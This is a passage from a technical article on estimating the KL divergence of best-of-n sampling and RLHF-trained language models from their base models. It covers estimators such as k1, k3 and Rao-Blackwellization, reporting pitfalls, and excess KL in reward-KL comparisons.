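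The formula's error is especially large in this test because the reward was the response's own log probability, so the best response was also the most likely one. A second test rewarded short answers, which also tend to be likely, and gave similar results. A reward model that gives higher scores to detailed answers would probably produce a smaller error on the same prompts.

### Sampling until a response passes

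A developer can also keep drawing until a response reaches a chosen reward threshold, instead of fixing n. Let w be the chance that a single draw passes. The resulting policy never returns a failing response, and every passing response becomes 1/w times as likely as before. The log density ratio is the same for every response the policy returns, so the KL is exactly log(1/w). If one draw in a hundred passes, the KL is 4.61 nats.

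Developers usually don't know w, but they can count draws. If a response first passes on draw M, Beirami and colleagues' estimate of the KL is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1),

or zero if the first draw passes. A response that passes on the fifth draw gives 2.08 nats. Single estimates are very noisy, but they are unbiased, meaning that their average over many runs is exactly log(1/w). The more obvious choice, log M, is too low on average. When half of all draws pass, it averages 0.51 nats, while the true KL is 0.69. Neither calculation needs the base model's probabilities.

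Threshold sampling takes 1/w draws on average, which we can compare with the n draws of best-of-n at equal KL. Suppose each response is improbable and all rewards are distinct. Best-of-100 then has a KL of 3.61 nats, and its response outscores a fresh draw from the base model 99.0% of the time. Threshold sampling with the same KL does so 98.7% of the time, but needs only 37 draws on average. If both methods use the same average number of draws, threshold sampling outscores the base model more often.

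When a reward has only two values, such as correct and incorrect, best-of-n approaches threshold sampling as n grows. It almost always returns a correct response, and it leaves the relative probabilities of the correct responses unchanged. Its KL therefore approaches log(1/p), where p is the base model's success rate. With p = 0.3 and n = 100, the KL is 1.2 nats, while the formula gives 3.6.

This error can occur even if every correct response is hundreds of tokens long and no two draws are identical. The accuracy condition above doesn't apply because it assumes distinct rewards, and the replacement estimator misses the error too, because each kept response has a tiny probability. For a pass-or-fail reward, it is better to calculate the KL from p directly. Best-of-n succeeds with probability s = 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, so

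KL = s log(s/p) + (1−s) log[(1−s)/(1−p)].

### Soft and blockwise best-of-n

In soft best-of-n, the developer draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). A β near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β gives the base model. If β stays fixed while n grows, the result approaches the tilted policy for that β.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved that the KL of soft best-of-n from the base model is at most

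log[ n / (1 + (n−1) exp(−1/β)) ].

The bound falls to zero as β grows and rises to log n as β approaches zero. Aminian and colleagues note that the log n limit is looser than the usual best-of-n formula. For a fixed β, the bound never exceeds 1/β, however large n is.

This bound is a poor substitute for the KL. Aminian and colleagues rescale rewards to ranks, so the base model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and β = 0.5, the bound is then 1.94 nats, but the KL is about 0.15 nats. On a plot with KL on the horizontal axis, using the bound would place the policy more than ten times too far to the right.

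Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, derived an exact expression for the density ratio that allows a better estimate. For a response with reward r, the ratio is the average of

n exp(r/β) / [exp(r/β) + Σ exp(rᵢ/β)],

where the sum runs over the rewards rᵢ of n − 1 other draws from the base model. A developer can estimate this from rewards alone, then average its logarithm over the responses that soft best-of-n returns.

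Their main theorem concerns a different KL, that of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. With n = 100, that is 0.014 nats at β = 0.5, so the two policies are nearly the same. At β = 0.1 the bound is 55 nats, which is no help. The theorem therefore gives no assurance for ordinary best-of-n, where β is effectively zero. In a three-response example by Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, best-of-10 has a KL of 1.23 nats and an average reward of 0.42, while the tilted policy earns 0.53 at the same KL. (With many improbable responses, best-of-n usually comes much closer to the best possible curve.)

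Blockwise best-of-n draws n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the best and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues proved that its KL is at most the usual best-of-n formula times the average number of blocks. With n = 4 and ten blocks of 20 tokens, this upper bound is 6.4 nats. For best-of-n on whole responses, the formula gives that value at about n = 1,600. Identical draws are more common among short blocks than among whole responses, so the blockwise bound is likely to be looser.

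### What the error does to published comparisons

Researchers usually estimate a trained model's KL from its own responses, which introduces its own errors, but they use the formula for best-of-n. A typical plot therefore compares an estimate for one method with an upper limit for the other. Beirami and colleagues list the curves of Gao and colleagues among those that rely on the formula.

The toy case shows how this can make identical policies look different. Best-of-4 answers A with probability 15/16. Suppose training produces a policy with the same probabilities. Both policies have a KL of 0.46 nats, but the formula gives 0.64 for best-of-4. The trained policy then appears to get the same reward with 28% less KL.

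Correcting the error lowers best-of-n's KL and leaves its reward unchanged. As long as reward rises with n, this can only improve best-of-n's reward at a given KL, so it strengthens any finding that best-of-n gets more reward per nat than a trained model. The correction does not undermine Stiennon and colleagues' finding that PPO moved farther from the base model for the same reward, or OpenAI's statement that best-of-n uses small amounts of KL more efficiently than reinforcement learning. It could overturn a finding that a trained model matches or beats best-of-n at equal KL.

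Once overoptimization begins and gold reward falls as n grows, moving the curve to the left lowers best-of-n's gold reward at a given KL instead of raising it. The peak also comes at a lower KL than the plot shows. So a claim that best-of-n can go farther than reinforcement learning before gold reward falls, or that it keeps more gold reward at high KL, could be wrong. The fitted shape of the curve could also change, because the error grows with n.

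The correction is probably negligible for long answers scored by a reward model with few ties. But KL is averaged over prompts, so a minority of prompts with short answers can shift it. Suppose that on a tenth of prompts the best answer has a base probability of 0.5, and that the formula is accurate on the rest. The average KL is then 3.3 nats instead of 3.6 at n = 100, and 9.1 instead of 10 at n = 60,000. If a trained model's lead over best-of-n depends on a gap of that size, it needs to be recalculated. With pass-or-fail rewards, the formula can overestimate the KL on every prompt that the base model sometimes solves.

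## Estimating the KL of a trained model

Best-of-n has a formula that bounds its KL from above, but a model trained by PPO or DPO does not. Computing the model's KL from the definition would mean summing over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the exact calculation is provably hard even for some language models much simpler than neural networks.

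Researchers therefore estimate KL from samples. They generate responses to a set of prompts with the optimized policy, compute the probability of every token under both models, and average some function of these probabilities. The result depends on that function, the sampling settings, the prompts and the length of the responses.

### k1, k2 and k3

The usual estimators come from a short blog post. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three functions of the log density ratio. For a response that the optimized policy wrote, let ℓ = log [π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]. Then

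k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

The term e^(−ℓ) is the density ratio turned upside down, the base model's probability divided by the policy's. In the toy case where training raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9, the estimators take these values:

| Response | Probability under the policy | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| B | 0.1 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
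| Average | | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |

The true KL is 0.368 nats. k1 is unbiased because its average over the policy's responses is the definition of KL. k3 is unbiased because e^(−ℓ) averages exactly 1:

Σ_y π(y|x) × π_base(y|x)/π(y|x) = Σ_y π_base(y|x) = 1.

Adding e^(−ℓ) − 1 therefore changes the individual values but not their average, as long as the policy gives some probability to every response the base model can write. k2 is biased, and in the toy case its average is too low.

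k2 and k3 are preferable to k1 because they are less noisy. When the policy is close to the base model, about half of the k1 values are negative, even though KL never is, and their average is small compared with their spread. For small ℓ, e^(−ℓ) is about 1 − ℓ + ℓ²/2, so the terms linear in ℓ cancel in k3, leaving about ℓ²/2, which is k2. Since e^(−ℓ) averages exactly 1, the same approximation makes the average of ℓ nearly equal to the average of ℓ²/2, so k2 has little bias in this range.

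Schulman tested the estimators on two bell curves of width 1, using ten million draws. With the centers 0.1 apart the true KL is 0.005 nats, and with the centers 1 apart it is 0.5. The post gives bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL:

| Estimator | Bias at 0.005 nats | Standard deviation at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Standard deviation at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
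| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At 0.005 nats, k1 needs about 200 times as many samples as k3 for the same precision. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator". But policies on a reward-KL plot often have a KL of several nats or more, well outside the range he tested.

### Why k3 fails at large KL

Suppose we move the two bell curves farther apart until the KL is K = 10 nats. The log density ratio ℓ then also follows a bell curve, with mean K and variance 2K. So k1 has a standard deviation of √(2K), or 4.5 nats, and averaging it over 1,000 responses gives a standard error of 0.14 nats. The inverted ratio e^(−ℓ) has a standard deviation of √(e^(2K) − 1), or about 22,000.

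For k3 as a whole, the standard deviation is √(e^(2K) − 1 − 2K). This reproduces Schulman's figures at 0.005 and 0.5 nats, but it is smaller than k1's only when K is below about 0.63 nats. At 2 nats, k3 is already 3.5 times as noisy as k1. (k2 does badly too. Its average here is K + K²/2, or 60 nats when the true KL is 10.)

In practice, the noise in k3 usually looks like bias, because most samples give an estimate that is too low. Half of the average of e^(−ℓ) comes from responses with ℓ below −10, which the policy produces about once in 250,000 responses. A sample of 1,000 almost never includes one, so e^(−ℓ) usually averages around 0.1 instead of 1. The k3 estimate is then about 0.9 nats lower than the k1 estimate from the same responses. If a sample does include one of these rare responses, it raises the k3 estimate by at least 22 nats.

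A researcher who used k3 this way would usually plot a policy with a true KL of 10 nats at about 9 nats. The best-of-n values on the same plot are, if anything, too high, so both errors favor the trained model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, dispute the claim that k3 is strictly better, noting that it can have severe bias or infinite variance when the two distributions differ in their tails or in which outcomes are possible. For example, take the earlier policy that always refuses harmful requests, where the base model refuses 10% of the time and the KL is 2.3 nats. Every response it writes has e^(−ℓ) = 0.1, so k3 gives 1.4 nats. The values are all identical, so their spread gives no sign of the error. A real trained model would still give non-refusals some tiny probability, which makes k3 unbiased in theory, but a sample of ordinary size would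 look the same.

Computing k3 for each token and summing the results mostly avoids the problem. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) write the KL of whole responses as the expected sum of the KLs between the two models' next-token distributions. At each position, the inverted ratio for the next token averages 1 regardless of the preceding tokens, so the sum of the token-level k3 values is also unbiased.

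The inverted ratio for a whole response is the product of the token ratios, so it can become extreme even when each token's ratio is moderate. Suppose 10 nats are spread evenly over 100 tokens, and each token is modeled as an independent shift of a normal distribution with a KL of 0.1 nats. Token-level k3, summed over the response, then has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, compared with 4.5 for k1 and 22,000 for whole-response k3. Token-level k3 can still fail if much of the KL comes from one token, such as the first word of a refusal.

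### Rao-Blackwellized estimation

To write a token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the KL between two models' next-token distributions can be computed exactly, without sampling. Amini and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) use this to estimate the KL over whole responses. They sample responses from the policy. At each position, including the one where the response ends, they compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions given the text so far, by summing over the vocabulary. They add these values over each response, then average over responses.

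This technique, called *Rao-Blackwellization*, replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. Amini and colleagues proved that the estimator is unbiased and never negative, and that its variance is never higher than k1's. In the toy case with a single-token answer, it returns 0.368 from one response, whichever answer the policy gives. For longer responses, some noise remains because the average at each token depends on the text sampled before it.

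The extra computation is small compared with running the models. But the estimator needs both models' full distributions at every position, whereas k1 needs only one log probability per token from each model. Schulman gave memory use and simpler code as reasons to use the sampled version instead.

Amini and colleagues tested several estimators on a GPT-2 model that writes movie reviews. They trained it with DPO to write positive ones, using a sentiment classifier to pick the preferred response in each pair. For 512 prompts, each the first two to eight tokens of a review, they drew 4,000 responses per prompt. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation when each estimate uses one, five or ten responses per prompt:

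| Estimator | 1 response | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Whole-response k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Rao-Blackwellization cuts the variance roughly in half, about as much as doubling the number of responses would, though k1 was already precise enough for most plots. Whole-response k3 was 16 times as noisy as k1, and its average was about half a nat too low. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical errors in computing the inverted ratio, though missing rare responses would also lower it. They tried multiplying k3's correction term, e^(−ℓ) − 1, by the factor that minimizes the estimator's variance, estimated from 1,000 samples. This removed the bias but did no better than k1.

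The error in k3 was largest for prompts with neutral or negative openings. The original model often continued these with a negative review, but the trained model seldom did. When the trained model did write one, the inverted ratio was enormous.

### Choices that change the reported number

Even with a good estimator, two papers can report different KLs for the same model. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the choices of direction, normalization and estimator as scattered across the literature. Several other choices that papers often leave out affect the reported KL as much.

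**Tokens or responses.** Some researchers report KL per response and others per token. *KDRL* (2025), which trains a reasoning model both to earn a reward and to match a teacher model, divides its KL from the teacher by the total number of tokens in the batch. A policy with 10 nats per 200-token response has 0.05 nats per token. Comparisons with best-of-n require the per-response figure, as does the cap on reward gain, σ√(2K). Using 0.05 in that formula would give a cap of 0.32σ instead of the correct 4.5σ.

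Multiplying a per-token KL estimate by the average response length doesn't always recover the per-response estimate, because the result depends on how the per-token figure was averaged. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a log density ratio of 2, and another has 190 tokens and a log density ratio of 8, so the average per response is 5 nats. Dividing the total log density ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.05 nats per token, and multiplying that by the average length of 100 gives the correct 5 nats. Averaging the two responses' own per-token values instead gives about 0.12, which leads to an estimate of 12 nats.

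A policy's KL from the base model grows with the length of its responses. At 0.05 nats per token, a policy that writes 100 tokens has a KL of 5 nats, and one that writes 400 tokens has a KL of 20. Reward models often favor long answers, so optimization can raise KL partly by making responses longer. Cutting responses off at a length limit lowers the estimated KL because it leaves out the contribution of the missing tokens. With a limit of 256 tokens, the 400-token policy would appear to have a KL of 12.8 nats.

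Longer responses do not in themselves add much KL. Suppose the base model stops after each token with probability 0.01 and the policy with probability 0.005, and they are otherwise identical. The average length doubles from 100 to 200 tokens, but the KL is only 0.31 nats. Code that omits the end-of-response token would give 1.00 nats, because that token has a log density ratio of −0.69.

**Temperature.** Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes a model's likely tokens even likelier, which changes the policy and therefore its KL. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy policy that answers A with probability 0.9 answers A 98.8% of the time, and its KL from the base model rises from 0.37 to 0.63 nats. A common shortcut is to sample at the lower temperature but score the responses with the probabilities at temperature 1. This gives 0.56 nats, which is not the KL of either policy.

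The effect is much larger over a long response. If a base model with no further training always chooses between two next tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, lowering the temperature to 0.5 moves it 0.08 nats per token from its distribution at temperature 1, or 16 nats over 200 tokens. Someone comparing models could easily mistake this for the effect of training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) evaluated each model at its training temperature, which at least keeps the policy the same as in training.

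**Truncated and greedy sampling.** Many systems discard unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If a base model keeps exactly 90% of the probability at each step, every remaining token becomes 1/0.9 times as likely. This adds log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats of KL per token, or 21 nats over 200 tokens, again without any training. Truncating the base model's distribution as well can make the KL infinite, because the trained policy may write a token that the truncated base model cannot. Truncating only the policy leaves k1 valid, provided it uses the rescaled probabilities. However, it biases k3 downward, because the policy can no longer write everything the base model can.

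*Greedy decoding* always picks the most likely next token, so the policy gives a single response to each prompt with probability 1. The KL is then minus the log of that response's probability under the base model. If the base model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, the KL is 44.6 nats. The KL can be this large even if the model has not been trained. Researchers who measure reward with greedy decoding but KL with ordinary sampling are plotting the reward of one policy against the KL of another.

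A trained model's average KL depends on the prompts used to estimate it, because training may change its answers to some prompts much more than others. Suppose a policy always refuses harmful requests, has a KL of 2.3 nats on those prompts, and matches the base model on all others. Its average KL is 0.23 nats if a tenth of the evaluation prompts are harmful, and 1.15 nats if half are. The best-of-n formula gives the same value for every prompt, so changing the mix of prompts can change the trained model's KL without changing the best-of-n value. A comparison should therefore use the same prompts for both KL and reward, and for every method. A small set of prompts also adds sampling error that more responses per prompt cannot remove.

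All of the estimators above assume that the optimized policy wrote the responses. This matters when scoring responses from an existing dataset instead of generating new ones, especially after DPO, which trains on such a dataset. If the base model wrote the responses, k1 averages to minus the forward KL, or −0.511 in the toy case. Flipping the sign gives a valid estimate of forward KL, which some published plots for DPO show, but not of KL. On the same responses, k3 averages 1.27, which is neither KL. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the result for tokens from any source other than the optimized policy is nonnegative but estimates neither KL. If people or another model wrote the responses, averaging k1 doesn't give a KL in either direction.

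A milder version of this error occurs during reinforcement learning, when the batch comes from a slightly older version of the policy. Amini and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a final comparison, generating fresh responses from the finished model is simpler.

### Estimators inside the training loss

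The choice of estimator can also change the trained model if developers use that estimator to compute the KL penalty. Different implementations of the penalty push training toward different policies, even with the same coefficient β. Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β could end at different KLs by chance. Equal β therefore doesn't imply equal KL, though papers sometimes identify their runs by β as if it did.

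Changing the policy's weights affects the KL through both the log density ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response. PPO traditionally subtracts k1 from the reward, which accounts for both effects. GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, instead adds k3 to the loss and differentiates it. This treats the sampled responses as fixed, so the gradient omits the change in how often the policy produces them.

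Tang and Munos worked out what this does. If developers put k1 in the loss, the penalty's average gradient is zero, because raising the log probability of some responses must lower that of others, and the effects cancel when weighted by the policy's probabilities. The penalty only adds noise, whatever β is. If they put k3 in the loss, the gradient is that of forward KL. The best policy is then no longer the tilted policy but

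π(y|x) = β π_base(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For responses of many tokens the match with forward KL is only partial, since the policy still writes the text that precedes each token.

We can compute the resulting KLs for two earlier examples with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, assuming a single-token answer and training that runs until the policy stops improving:

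| Penalty | Base success rate 50%, β = 0.455 | Base success rate 1%, β = 0.218 |
|---|---|---|
| k1 subtracted from the reward | 0.37 nats | 1.61 nats |
| k3 in the loss | 0.22 nats | 3.10 nats |
| k1 in the loss | 0.69 nats | 4.61 nats |

Putting k3 in the loss gives a lower KL than the standard penalty when the base model often succeeds, and nearly twice the KL when it rarely does, so no fixed adjustment to β would make the two penalties equivalent. The higher KL in the second case fits Liu and colleagues' finding that k3 in the loss only loosely restrains the policy on responses it generates much more often than the base model does.

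k2 behaves the opposite way to k1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes k1 as having the right value but the wrong gradient when placed in the loss, and k2 as having the wrong value but the right gradient. Liu and colleagues proved that k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward, as long as the current policy wrote the responses. Their proof treats a whole response as one action. When developers apply k2 token by token, as Tang and Munos point out, the gradient leaves out each token's influence on the KL of later ones.

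Experiments on language models support much of this. Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on math problems with β between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, the runs that stayed stable performed about as well as runs with no penalty. With k3 in the loss, forward KL stayed lower than with k1 in the reward, as the theory predicts. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a run with k1 in the loss on a diffusion model, which generates text by a different process. The KL estimate fell below zero while the policy drifted and training collapsed.

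The differences may be small when the policy stays near the base model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems and found that using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL. They suggest that KL and forward KL were nearly equal in these runs. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a much larger KL. In that experiment, the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced KL, while using k3 in the loss reduced it little.

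Noise in the penalty also affects training, even when the penalty's gradient is right on average. Amini and colleagues trained their movie-review model five times with a k1 penalty and five times with a Rao-Blackwellized one. Final reward and final KL varied widely across the k1 runs and much less across the others. They then trained 18 models with each penalty, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% came from the Rao-Blackwellized runs. A gap between two algorithms on a reward-KL plot can therefore come partly from how their developers estimated the penalty, even if the developers measured the finished models' KL correctly.

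## How much KL a reward gain needs, and how much is excess

We can explain why policies at the same KL gain different amounts of reward by splitting each policy's KL into the amount its reward gain required and the excess.

For a policy π, take the tilted policy with the same average reward. Then

KL(π ‖ π_base) = KL(π_tilted ‖ π_base) + KL(π ‖ π_tilted).

The tilted policy has the highest average reward for its KL, so the first term on the right, the *needed KL*, is the least KL that could produce this reward. The second term, the *excess KL*, is zero only if π is the tilted policy.

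The proof takes a few lines. By definition, the tilted policy's log density ratio for each response is r/β − log Z. Averaging it over the tilted policy's own responses gives

KL(π_tilted ‖ π_base) = E_tilted[r]/β − log Z.

Averaging the same log ratio over the responses of π gives

KL(π ‖ π_base) − KL(π ‖ π_tilted) = E_π[r]/β − log Z.

We chose the tilted policy so that the two average rewards are equal. The right sides are therefore equal, and so are the left sides.

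In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) derived a more general equality that covers policies with different rewards. If π and a tilted policy have the same KL from the base model, the KL of π from the tilted policy equals π's shortfall in reward divided by β. A policy that gets nearly the highest possible reward for its KL must therefore be close to the tilted policy. How close depends on β, since a shortfall of 0.1 means a KL of 0.1 nats at β = 1 but 1 nat at β = 0.1.

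### An example with normal rewards

Suppose the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each individual response is improbable. A reward gain of g then needs a KL of at least g²/2. Best-of-20 has a KL of 2.05 nats. We can compare it at the same KL with the tilted policy and with threshold sampling, which here accepts only draws with a reward above 1.13, about 13% of them.

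| Policy | KL | Gain | Needed KL | Excess KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 2.05 | 2.02 | 2.05 | 0 |
| Best-of-20 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 1.74 | 0.30 |
| Threshold sampling | 2.05 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 0.72 |

The excess KL comes from the shape of the reward distribution. Tilting only shifts the bell curve. Best-of-20 also narrows it to a standard deviation of about 0.53, which adds KL without raising the average reward. Threshold sampling cuts the curve off at 1.13, which adds more.

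Changes that don't affect the reward also add excess KL. Suppose the base model opens 13.5% of its responses with a heading at every reward level, and training produces the tilted policy from the table but with a heading on every response. The headings add log(1/0.135), or 2 nats, which brings the policy's KL to 4.05 nats, of which 2.05 are needed and 2 are excess.

The heading adds 2 nats to the policy's KL without changing its reward. The policy then has the same KL as best-of-155, which gains about 2.66, so it looks much worse than best-of-n at equal KL. Without the heading, it would have beaten best-of-20 at 2.05 nats.

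The total of 4.05 nats correctly measures how far the model has moved from the base model. It is misleading as a measure of how hard the proxy was optimized, for which needed KL is closer to what we want. But for a given base model, reward and set of prompts, needed KL depends only on the reward gain, so matching two methods on needed KL is the same as matching them on proxy reward.

To estimate the split for a real policy, a developer can measure its KL and reward gain, then reweight samples from the base model to find the tilted policy with the same gain. The excess is the difference between the two KLs, so an error in either one affects it. For example, the usual best-of-n formula overstates the KL for short answers, and the overstatement will be counted as excess.

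The split between needed and excess KL also depends on which reward is measured. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards are both normal, with a correlation of 0.5. Best-of-20 on the proxy raises the gold reward by 0.93 standard deviations, which needs 0.44 nats. Best-of-20 uses 2.05 nats, so 1.61 are excess for the gold reward, compared with 0.30 for the proxy.

### How close best-of-n comes to the best curve

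Several papers conclude that best-of-n is nearly optimal for its KL, but they make different assumptions and don't all define "optimal" the same way.

When each response is improbable, best-of-n is exactly a tilted policy for the reward log F, where F is the fraction of the base model's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by nFⁿ⁻¹, which equals n times exp((n−1) log F), so β = 1/(n−1). In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate best-of-n and found a lower bound on their training objective that has the same form. The bound is (n−1) times the average of log F, minus the KL. They note that best-of-n is not the optimal policy for the original reward.

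Best-of-n is optimal if the original reward is a constant plus a multiple of log F. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that for continuous rewards this is the only case in which best-of-n and the tilted policy coincide. Such a reward has a maximum value, and its probability density falls off exponentially below it. Normally distributed rewards have a different shape, which is why best-of-20 falls short in the table above. With a finite vocabulary of d equally likely responses, the match is only approximate, and the KL between the two policies shrinks roughly as 1/d². For n = 10 and d = 100, this KL is about 0.00002 nats.

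Yang and colleagues proved that, as responses get longer, the KL per token between the best-of-n policy and the tilted policy approaches zero. Their proof assumes that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution, that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards, and that n grows exponentially with the response length m, as exp(mδ). When responses are long, the best of the n almost always has token frequencies close to the tilted policy's.

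Real language models do not generate tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and to rewards that are sums of local terms. The extended proof covers a penalty for repeating a word, but not a reward for a correct final answer, which depends on the whole response.

The other conditions are also hard to meet. At δ = 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response requires n = 22,000. Even a gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token response. For normally distributed rewards, the excess KL of best-of-n similarly rises with n, from 0.30 nats at n = 20 to 0.66 at n = 1,000, while its share of the total KL falls from 15% to 11%.

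Yang and colleagues also ran numerical tests without the long-response assumption. For randomly generated distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible responses, the KL between best-of-n and the tilted policy never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible responses, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The 0.01-nat result may partly reflect how they generated the rewards, which they defined as the log of a second random distribution. If that distribution comes from rescaling uniform random numbers, a common method, the reward is almost exactly a constant plus log F, the one case in which the two policies coincide.

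Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, measured success by win rate instead of average reward. The win rate is the chance that a response from the optimized policy outscores a fresh one from the base model. They argued that preference data reveal only which response is better, so the size of a reward difference has no fixed meaning. (Under the Bradley–Terry model it does have one, because a larger difference means more agreement among labelers.)

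The win rate is the average of F, so the policy with the highest win rate for its KL is the base model tilted toward responses with high F. Gui and colleagues proved that when rewards are continuous, best-of-n, with a win rate of n/(n+1), is less than one percentage point below this optimum at every n. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy wins 67.6%. At n = 20 the gap is below 0.01 percentage points.

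For the three policies in the earlier example, all at 2.05 nats, changing the measure changes the ranking:

| Policy | Gain | Excess KL for gain | Win rate | Excess KL for win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted toward reward | 2.02 | 0 | 92.4% | 0.47 |
| Best-of-20 | 1.87 | 0.30 | 95.2% | 0.001 |
| Threshold sampling | 1.63 | 0.72 | 93.5% | 0.31 |

The policy with the highest average reward has the lowest win rate. It still produces some mediocre responses, which lose comparisons. A few very high scores raise its average, but each counts as only one win. A plot of win rate against KL therefore makes best-of-n look better than a perfectly trained policy that maximizes reward with a KL penalty, even though the trained policy has a higher average reward at the same KL.

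Two policies can also be close on such a plot but behave differently. Beirami and colleagues considered a model with three possible responses, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-n and the optimal policy had very similar curves of win rate against KL, although the policies could be far apart. At n = 4, best-of-n has a KL of 0.445 nats and gives the three responses probabilities of 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344. The optimal policy at the same KL gives them probabilities of 0.041, 0.552 and 0.408. Counting ties as half a win, their win rates are 71.7% and 72.4%, but the optimal policy gives the worst response five times as often.

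Best-of-n can also fall well short of the best reward-KL curve when there are few possible responses and success is measured by average reward. In the three-response example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, it comes close to that curve only when n reaches about 50.

All these results concern the reward that best-of-n uses to choose among samples. Aminian and colleagues point out that earlier theory assumed this was the true reward. With an imperfect proxy, best-of-n may be nearly optimal for the proxy but far from optimal for the gold reward, as in the example with a correlation of 0.5.

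### How KL is divided among prompts

A policy can also have excess KL because it moves too far on some prompts and not far enough on others. The identity still holds when we average reward and KL over prompts, as long as the tilted policy uses the same β on every prompt.

Suppose rewards are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. A tilted policy with β = 1 everywhere has an average KL of 2.5 nats and an average gain of 5. Another policy has a KL of 2.5 nats on every prompt:

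| Division of KL | KL on narrow prompts | KL on wide prompts | Gain on narrow prompts | Gain on wide prompts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same β | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 5.00 |
| Same KL | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.24 | 6.71 | 4.47 |

The policy with equal KL on every prompt is a tilted policy on each prompt taken separately, so no single prompt has any excess. But its gain of 4.47 needs an average of only 2 nats, so 0.5 of its 2.5 nats are excess. Along the best curve, β is the extra reward per extra nat. Here β is 0.45 on the narrow prompts and 1.34 on the wide ones, so moving a little KL from narrow prompts to wide ones would raise the average reward.

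Best-of-n with a fixed n has nearly the same KL on every prompt, because the usual formula depends only on n. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by approximating best-of-n, under strong assumptions, as a tilted policy whose β is proportional to the spread of rewards on each prompt.

In the example, best-of-32 has a KL of 2.5 nats on every prompt and an average gain of about 4.14. The minimum KL for that gain is 1.71 nats. Of the remaining 0.78 nats, 0.36 come from the shape of the reward distribution on each prompt and 0.43 from how the KL is divided among prompts. So on a plot of average reward, a model trained with a single β has an advantage over best-of-n that is unrelated to how well either method optimizes any one prompt.

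A developer could remove most of this disadvantage by varying n. Using best-of-3 on the narrow prompts and best-of-244 on the wide ones gives a reward gain of about 4.6 at about the same average KL as best-of-32 on every prompt, but it takes nearly four times as many draws.

A fixed n is already the right choice for win rate, because F is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, however widely the rewards vary. Gui and colleagues proved that the optimal policy has the same KL and the same win rate on every prompt.

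Which division is better for the gold reward depends on why some prompts have a wide spread of proxy rewards. If responses to those prompts differ more in quality, a common β puts the optimization where it is most useful. If the proxy's errors are larger on those prompts, a common β optimizes hardest where the proxy is least reliable, and a fixed n limits the resulting loss of gold reward.

### How KL is divided among tokens

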